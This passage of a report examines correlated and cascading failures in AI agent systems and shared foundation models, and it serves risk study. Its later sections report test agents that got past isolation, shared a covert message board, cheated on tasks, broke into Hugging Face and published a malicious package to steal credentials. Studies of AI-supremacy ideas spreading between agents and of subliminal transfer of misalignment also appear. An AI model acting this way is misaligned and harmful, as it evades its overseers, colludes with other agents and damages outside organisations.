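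Connected agents do not always amplify errors. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that, when some members were unreliable, groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents in several network shapes.

### The same error in every agent

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared errors that spread from one agent to others with errors that reach several agents from a shared source. They gave a factual error either to one agent or, through the shared task description, to every agent that read it. They used three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a hierarchy, a debate and a vote. The questions required combining facts from several documents.

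Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average across the six arrangements when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points in each arrangement when all its agents received the error. The accuracy of a mesh of agents on a smaller model fell from 38% to 8%.

The beta-factor model predicts this pattern, since agents can outvote or correct one faulty agent but not an error they all share. The shared cause here was a false input, not a defect in the foundation model, so the experiment gives no estimate of β. It does show that testers who plant errors only in single agents could badly underestimate the effect of a shared error.

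### Text that agents pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that lead an agent to promote them to other agents. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One of them began with instructions to spread an ideology, which it could do only by direct message. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if a language model judged that its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

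An ideology of AI supremacy over people spread among agents that ran on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a passion for whales, spread much more easily. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so an outside replication would be valuable.

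The researchers also tested separating the agents. In one version, the first agent could write to all five others. In another, it could write to only one, which could then pass the idea on to the rest. Few agents took up the idea in the separated version, because it usually failed at the second step. But the researchers had tuned the messages for the open version, and messages tuned for the separated version might have done better. A single bottleneck seems to be a useful barrier against text not designed to get past it.

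*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports less reassuring figures for larger groups. It simulated groups of 30 agents that exchanged files, with three groups for each model. The self-spreading content reached 90–100% of agents on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% on Kimi-K2.6 and 60–80% on GPT-5.6 Luna. In some runs it passed through eight agents in succession.

The content reached about one new agent every two time steps, whereas in the simplest theoretical models the spread speeds up. The paper attributes this steady pace to how often agents exchanged files. If so, limiting exchanges would slow the spread even without making any agent harder to infect, and a response team would have more time than under exponential growth.

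These results partly support Nagaraj and Lee's expectation that mixing models would slow chains, since some models resisted a harmful idea that spread on others. Mixing would help little against content that spreads on every model, and the harmless ideas spread on nearly all of them. It would also require knowing which models resist, and resistance to one kind of content may not extend to another. GPT-5.4 resisted the harmful ideology, but the newer GPT-5.6 Luna was clearly vulnerable to the content in the shared files.

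### Checks between agents

Xie and colleagues also tested a filter as a barrier between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. When a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the filter blocks it and sends the message back for correction. Depending on the setting, it looks up some or all of the uncertain claims, or passes them on with a label. The next table shows averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, are a rough measure of cost.

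| Check | Final result free of the false claim | Final result free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim filter, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim filter, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim filter, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guardrail on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
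| Guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The two guards in the last rows mostly kept the false claim out by stopping the work. A regulator who looked only at the first column of percentages would miss this and think the guards were fairly good. The averages also hide weak spots. In the LangGraph framework, the fast filter kept one kind of disguised claim out of only 58% of results.

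In a further test, the researchers removed the filter's power to block messages, so it could only detect errors. Just 3% of results were then free of the false claim, about the same as with no protection. Delay also let more work build on an error. When the researchers corrected an error at the second step, one round of work already depended on it, compared with about four rounds at the sixth step.

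An extra agent that inspects messages can also help. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. But the checker can itself be faulty. Jia and colleagues instructed Table-Critic's judge to trust the answers it received, then put errors into those answers. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it still solved 71%, because DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the bad instruction and challenged the answers.

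GPT-5 did better in other tests. When the fault in MetaGPT was invented information, the system kept 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. A more capable model can therefore stop some errors and pass on others more faithfully, so an operator cannot assume that an upgrade will lower every escalation probability.

Luo and colleagues compared their early-warning program, which follows both the messages and the network, with simpler ones. In attacks, it warned about 10 rounds before the first openly harmful message, compared with about 6 for a program that read only the content. In failures without an attacker, such as those due to short memory or overloaded agents, it warned 3.4 rounds ahead, compared with 0.4. A program that used only the shape of the network gave false alarms in 32% of healthy but intense exchanges, compared with 7% for the combined program.

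### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also affect one another without exchanging messages. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure:

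1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Have the teacher write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers.
3. Remove anything that refers to the trait.
4. Train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on what remains.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare the answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

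In the original experiments, the student took on the teacher's preference. The experiments also covered misalignment, a tendency to act against what the developers intended. Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with small open models and added actors, politicians and chess moves. They trained each student on 10,000 lists, using up to five random starting points.

The effect appeared in the replication, but it depended on the model, the trait and the task. It was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, where students named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers if their teacher favoured him and about 0.06% if their teacher was neutral. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral8B. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

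This kind of coupling has no industrial counterpart. The hydrocarbon film that spread from the Belgian refinery was also easy to overlook, but a chemist could have found it on the oxygen bottle. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from neutral ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Inspecting the data for harmful content would probably not reveal the trait. An operator would need to know which model produced the data, so an information exchange modelled on Article 9 would have to include the origin of training data. Disconnecting the teacher after training would not remove the trait, because the student keeps what it has learned.

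Testing the student for the teacher's known defect may not be enough either. In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's trait itself.

Two uncertainties limit what operators should conclude from the replication. The student always had the same base model as the teacher, so the results don't show whether a different base model would block the transfer. The cause of the effect is also disputed. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an argument that it is an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. The replication used LoRA, so it cannot settle the dispute.

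### The 41% to 87% failure rates

The failure rates of 41% to 87% that articles often quote for groups of AI agents come from test tasks, though some articles present them as experience from production. Future AGI's blog post *why do multi agent llm systems fail* attributes the range, 41% to 86.7%, to UC Berkeley research on "standard benchmarks". That research is Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes that study's data as more than 1,600 annotated records of runs in seven popular frameworks.

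*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.77% of the failures in the same research to how people had specified the system, 36.94% to agents working at cross purposes and 21.30% to poor checking of the results. These percentages are shares of the failures, not failure rates.

The rates also don't measure cascades, so neither 41% nor 87% is an escalation probability. A group fails a task if it gives a wrong answer for any reason, including a misunderstanding in the first agent or a question that is too hard. The results also vary greatly with the task and the system. In Jia and colleagues' tests without any injected fault, MetaGPT with GPT-5 failed about 1% of its coding tasks, and Camel with the same model failed 62% of its shopping tasks.

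### Could such tests supply an escalation probability?

Xie and colleagues' figures of 0.37 to 0.92 per link come closest to an escalation probability, and they are well above the invented 0.1 in the five-operator example. With four neighbours and a probability of 0.37, each adoption would directly cause about 1.5 others, above the threshold for growth. But adopting a false statement is seldom a severe failure. If one adoption in 100 led to severe harm, the escalation probability would be between about 0.004 and 0.009 per round. None of these experiments measured that fraction, which would depend heavily on what the agent is allowed to do.

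The figures for the same falsehood also vary with how the agents are arranged. If an agent's response depends on the group around it, testers would have to measure that response again in each group, whereas engineers can reuse results for similar tanks.

Yu and colleagues offer a partial solution to this problem. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined the responses along the network to predict the effect on the final output, much as the domino formula combines the responses of single tanks. About 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates, and an ordinary operator could make that many. The predicted ranking of the test conditions, from least to most affected, agreed well with the observed ranking. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the network.

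The method was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. Its scores measure how much an output changes, as judged by another language model, not how often a task fails. Such tests could help an operator decide which links to protect first, but they could not yet provide the failure frequency that a risk budget needs.

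The groups in these experiments were also small, from a handful of agents to 30, and mostly did tasks with known answers. In each experiment, the researchers could see and change every agent, which competing companies would be unlikely to allow. Models change quickly, and OpenAI has already moved from GPT-5, which *MAS-FIRE* used, to GPT-5.6. The same harmful idea spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, so a rate measured on one model is weak evidence about its replacement.

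## Measurements of dependence on a few foundation models

Estimating β, the fraction of failures in the beta-factor model that affect every system at once, requires knowing how many AI systems share a foundation model or another component and how often those systems fail together. Researchers and financial authorities have started to count shared components, and several research teams have measured how often different models make the same mistake.

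### What AI agents run on

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose AI agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, such as ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. Nine of the agents explicitly let customers choose between model providers.

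Agents can share protocols as well as models. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Agents that follow it may run quite different code, but a flaw in the protocol's rules could still affect all 20.

The index counts products, not users or tasks, and it leaves out companies' internal agents and specialised ones, such as those that only write code. It therefore cannot show what share of all AI agents runs on GPT. Staufer and colleagues also relied mostly on public documents, because only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

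Concentration lets testers examine a handful of models thoroughly, but it also attracts attackers. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the gain from breaking a shared model can grow with the number of agents that run on it, while the effort required stays the same.

### What financial firms report

The best surveys of reliance on common suppliers come from finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and 130 regulators around the world. Among the firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of firms.

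The percentages for models add up to far more than 100, so many firms use several providers. At least a third must use both OpenAI and Google. A second provider makes a firm safer if it can switch to that provider when the first one fails. If it uses one provider for customer service and the other for fraud checks, it can lose a service when either provider fails, so it is exposed to two sources of failure instead of one. The percentages do not show which arrangement is more common.

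The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have repeatedly surveyed firms about AI. The 2024 figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), except the number of firms, which comes from Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The later figures come from the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

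| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Share of AI systems that came from third parties | about 33% | 39% |
| Top three cloud providers' share of those reported | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers' share of those reported | 44% | 54% |

Reliance on a few suppliers seems to have grown, but the 2024 and 2026 surveys are not directly comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the firms surveyed and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed 2026 results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The 2026 survey also counted providers that offer models through an API (a connection between programs), so its category of model provider may differ from the one used in 2024.

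The 54% is a share of supplier relationships, not of firms. Suppose 100 firms each name two model providers, which makes 200 relationships, and the top three providers have 108 of them. The number of firms that depend on the top three might be as low as 54, if each of those firms uses two of the three, or as high as 100, if nearly every firm combines one of the three with a smaller provider. A regulator who wants to know how many firms would suffer if a model failed needs the share of firms, which can't be calculated from the published percentage.

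Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, a larger share than they supplied of AI systems overall. Firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan. The damage from a shared failure may be limited for now, because only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions, and people made the decisions.

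### Why agreement on wrong answers matters

Supplier counts show how many firms could fail together, but not how similarly their systems behave. Researchers measure this similarity by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

Shared errors are better evidence of dependence between models than shared right answers. Two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly will both be right on at least 90% of them, even if their developers have nothing in common. Both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 5%, or 20 times as many, if their errors were identical. With identical errors, an operator that used one model to check the other would catch none of its mistakes.

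It also matters whether the two models give the same wrong answer, because matching answers look like confirmation, while different ones may prompt someone to look more closely.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used two large public sets of multiple-choice test results, one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and one from Stanford University's Helm project. For each pair of models, they counted how often the answers matched on questions both had got wrong. They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how much a shared developer or architecture (a model's basic design) added to the rate of matching.

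| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Matching wrong answers expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Matching wrong answers observed, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |

A shared developer, a shared architecture and higher accuracy all raised agreement. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often, roughly six times the effect of a shared developer. A company that buys the two best models from different suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

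Some of this agreement may have causes other than a shared defect. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so good models may tend to choose them. An error in the answer key would also make every model that gave the right answer appear to make the same mistake. Some questions do seem to mislead almost every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine.

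Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. In the simulation, each firm uses a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% got no interview, and the rate was higher still when every firm used the same model. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were necessarily errors.

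### Follow-up studies in 2026

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of misleading questions. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to the same questions to estimate how often the two would give the same wrong answer by chance. This keeps two models from counting as closely related just because both chose a wrong answer that most models chose. They then measured how far the pair's agreement exceeded chance, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum).

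They also looked for a way to predict shared errors without knowing who built a model. They compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, as in a zip file. Compressing two texts together saves more space if they share many patterns. The pairs of models with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Similarity of meaning did not help predict shared errors, as the most similar pairs scored 0.141 and the least similar scored 0.139.

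An operator could use such a test to choose a checker that is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes, but the relationship is modest. Only four of the ten question sets, taken individually, showed a relationship that the researchers could clearly distinguish from none. Even the least similar pairs of models shared more errors than chance would predict.

Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures are harder to interpret because the models may have seen some of the outcomes during training.

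### Programs written by several models

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority's answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write a program from the same specification and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

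Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and accepted 48 programs that passed an initial test. They then ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same.

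Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Other tasks could give different results, because the experiment used a single specification and Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of tool, model and language.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and this share fell below 30% when a single model wrote all the programs. The choice of model made much more difference than the programming language or the wording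 of the request.

Mixing models is therefore worthwhile, though it gives much less protection than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. The 1986 result may explain why some dependence remains, because the human programmers had trouble with the same difficult parts of the specification. Changing suppliers can remove a defect in one supplier's model but not an ambiguity in the instructions that every model receives.

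### Different suppliers, same model

According to Staufer and colleagues, the Breeze agents offered by HubSpot, a business software company, support only OpenAI's models and select among them automatically. Suppose a bookshop uses Breeze and a travel agency builds its own assistant directly on an OpenAI model. The bookshop has a contract with HubSpot and the agency has one with OpenAI, so their supplier lists might not overlap, but a defect in the OpenAI model could affect both.

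If the agency switched to another company's model, the two businesses could still depend on the same cloud provider or share some of the software around their models. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that gives it access to tools and other services. Two agents with different models could use the same open-source harness and so share any fault in it.

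Models may also be connected in ways that are not public. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions. On those questions, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for all pairs of models. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Matching errors do not prove a common origin, but these would give a regulator good reason to ask both companies about one.

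### Maps of suppliers instead of maps of distance

The bookshop might be in Lisbon and the travel agency in Toronto, with neither aware of the other. Grouping sites by distance works for most chemical plants, but it would never put these two businesses together. A map of their suppliers would, if it continued past HubSpot to OpenAI.

Authorities are trying to draw such maps, but the Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, reported that their monitoring of AI was at an early stage and that they lacked data and standard categories. It proposed indicators of how critical a supplier is, how many firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. It also listed dependence on third parties among the weaknesses that are particularly hard to monitor.

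Firms often know little about their supply chains beyond their immediate supplier. The Bank of England and the FCA run the AI Consortium, a forum for discussing AI in finance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February describe firms with limited knowledge of how suppliers design their models and when they update them, with updates often coming at short notice. One of the Consortium's groups was working with an industry taskforce to make supply chains more transparent, including hardware, cloud services, data and foundation models. In June, another group examined how reliance on shared technical components could create common points of failure across firms.

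Researchers have mapped some of these links from public sources. Kim and colleagues cite *Ecosystem Graphs*, a 2023 project by Bommasani and colleagues that documents how models share components. Such maps depend on what companies disclose and on how finely the person drawing them divides systems into components. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content moderation service, which looks like a single component to an outside auditor. Someone with internal access would see a foundation model, filters and queues for human review. A map that records only the service would omit the foundation model.

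Tests of behaviour could fill some of these gaps. Researchers found the unexplained match between the Google and Writer models in published test results, without any company's cooperation. Kim and colleagues recommend that the organisations that run leaderboards, which rank models by test results, continuously track the errors that models share. A regulator could compare the results with its map of suppliers and investigate pairs of models that behave alike but have no recorded link. Such tests would not find a shared cloud provider, because models that give completely different answers can still run in the same data centre.

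If a deployer supplies no usable data, an authority could assume that the deployer runs on the most widely used model until it shows otherwise, much like the Italian procedure's 1,000-metre default. This would give the deployer a reason to find out and disclose which model it uses.

A map of suppliers would produce groups that are too large, the opposite problem from a map of distances. If 76% of financial firms use OpenAI, one group would contain most of the industry, and its members could hardly exchange safety information the way three neighbouring chemical plants can. An authority could make the groups smaller by including only firms that use the same model for the same critical service, such as approving payments. Information about the model itself would probably have to pass through the provider, the only party that deals with every member directly or through resellers.

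### From test errors to β

None of these measurements gives a β for severe harm, and Tieman and Markou's results vary widely even on test questions. They give four example pairs of models on one set of difficult science questions. Among attempts where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. If the two models in a pair are wrong equally often, each repeats at most about 4% of the other's errors in the pair with the least overlap, and at most about 63% in the pair with the most. An operator that used one of these figures as its β would get very different answers depending on which pair it tested.

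Those fractions also include agreement that arises by chance or because a question is hard for every model. More importantly, a wrong answer on a science test is not a severe failure. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or other surrounding software, so their figures do not show how often two finished products would cause the same harm.

These measurements could overstate or understate the risk of shared failures. Two companies might use the same model with different instructions and controls, so that an error causes harm at only one of them. But an outage or a faulty update can affect every customer of a model at once, even if tests had never shown an unusual number of shared errors. Discussing attacks, AI Consortium members similarly noted that dependencies between firms can cause correlated failures even where the underlying models differ.

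Nagaraj and Lee call fitting their model to real deployment data the central open problem. That would require records of which deployers were running which model version when a failure occurred, and which of them were harmed. Surveys that count supplier relationships do not collect this information, and neither do leaderboards.

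## Incidents in deployed AI and software systems

Companies do not routinely publish the records needed to estimate β. The nearest substitute is what companies and governments disclose after serious incidents, and six cases from 2024 to 2026 provide at least some of the facts. In three, one fault hit many customers of the same company at once. In the other three, AI agents entered computer systems that belonged to someone else.

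Companies and journalists mostly report severe or strange incidents, so these six cases cannot show how often failures spread. None was a catastrophe, so they are also poor evidence about the largest cascades. The agent incidents began in tests or research, not in commercial products.

### Two outages with a shared cause

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. The incident is a clear recent example of a common-mode failure in software, although it did not involve foundation models or AI agents. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so an average of roughly 109,000 computers crashed for each minute it was available.

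Customers noticed immediately because their screens went blue. Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes, but many crashed computers could not start normally and needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the Windows computers with its software were back online on 25 July, six days after the update. By then Delta Air Lines had cancelled about 7,000 flights. No computer passed the fault to another, so the reproduction number was zero.

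Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare distributes across its network for a machine-learning model that distinguishes human visitors from bots. Software that reads the file began to fail. According to Cloudflare, the failures began at 11:20 UTC, an automated test raised the alarm at 11:31, and staff began to investigate a minute later. They first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally again at 14:30, after they restored an earlier version of the file.

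Users could not reach the ChatGPT or Claude websites for part of that day, although different companies build the two models. An employee who kept one as a backup for the other may have lost both. A map of suppliers would have shown this shared dependency only if it included the company that carries traffic for both websites.

### Withdrawing an update from everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act impulsively. OpenAI said about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version in the few days it was available.

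Users complained publicly over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that its tests before the release had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company gave this warning too little weight and released the model.

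The episode supports one argument for shared models, that a provider can correct a fault for everyone at once. ChatGPT's users did not have to install anything or even know there was a problem. If they had been spread over hundreds of separate models with the same tendency, each developer would have had to discover and correct the fault alone, and some probably never would have.

The beta-factor model leaves out this advantage because it counts how often failures occur, not how long they last. If five operators share a model and its provider corrects a fault for all of them in one day, they lose five operator-days in total. If each instead had its own model with its own fault, and each smaller developer needed ten days to find it, they would lose 50. The shared fault could still be worse if the operators were hospitals that normally cover for one another.

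The argument depends on several conditions. The provider must still control the model, which it does not when customers have downloaded copies. The failed systems must be able to receive the correction, and many of the crashed Windows computers could not. Someone must also notice the fault, and excessive flattery is easier to notice than a small rise in wrong answers about tax. Restoring the old version also does not undo decisions that people made on the new version's advice, or remove what another model has learned from its answers.

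A provider that can update every user's system at once can fix a problem for all of them, but it can also harm all of them. It could keep most of the benefit with less of the danger by releasing new versions in stages and keeping the ability to withdraw them everywhere immediately.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability internally. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. It had intended each agent to work in isolation, but the agents all obtained software from one internal service and found that they could leave messages for one another there.

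OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

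The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 that had already found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so 58% is not an escalation probability. If the true number was 20,000, for example, only 3.5% joined the attack. The investigators also found that the agents that went looking for ways to cheat were usually those given an impossible task, so the share that joined might be quite different in a test without such tasks.

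More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, which is more than five doublings. Growth from 50 to the 700 attackers took most of the next three days, though it was fewer than four doublings. Some of this later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The operator kept adding agents that could be drawn in, whereas simple models of contagion assume a fixed population.

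At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed and that OpenAI had confirmed break-ins to four accounts on four publicly available services.

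The next table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test, and those on call advise that they need not stop it |
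| 5 July | The shared software service has failed. Responders find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible, and says it has informed law enforcement |
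| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of the breach four days after OpenAI's agents had left. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It also says in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant.

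The repair of 5 and 6 July removed the route agents had been using, but they had a message board again less than three days later. Some of them ran on a research model OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was open. So they were coupled by a shared training history as well as by a link, and engineers could close the link without changing that history.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), noze's blog summary of Hugging Face's detailed report, several layers of Hugging Face's security had produced signals, but nobody connected them during the attack. The two busiest days of the attack were a Saturday and a Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day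 of the week.

The attack ended partly because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and partly because Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI's own systems remained exposed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared software service and used it to regain control of the service. As with the burn in Belgium, the original accident caused further damage days after it had ended.

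OpenAI also had trouble listing everything it needed to switch off. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but another version turned up on 29 July. An authority that asks many companies for an inventory should expect similar gaps.

### Who investigated

Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from the two companies. Their separate records agree on the main dates, which makes the dates more reliable than either company's explanation. Hugging Face believes that agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

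Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier training incidents or how well OpenAI had responded. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say this affected nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions.

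METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within two days it had begun a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs in which a model had entered the real systems of three organisations. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

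In one of the three incidents, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers and automated tools install code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it, including a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. In a short chain of compromises, the model obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

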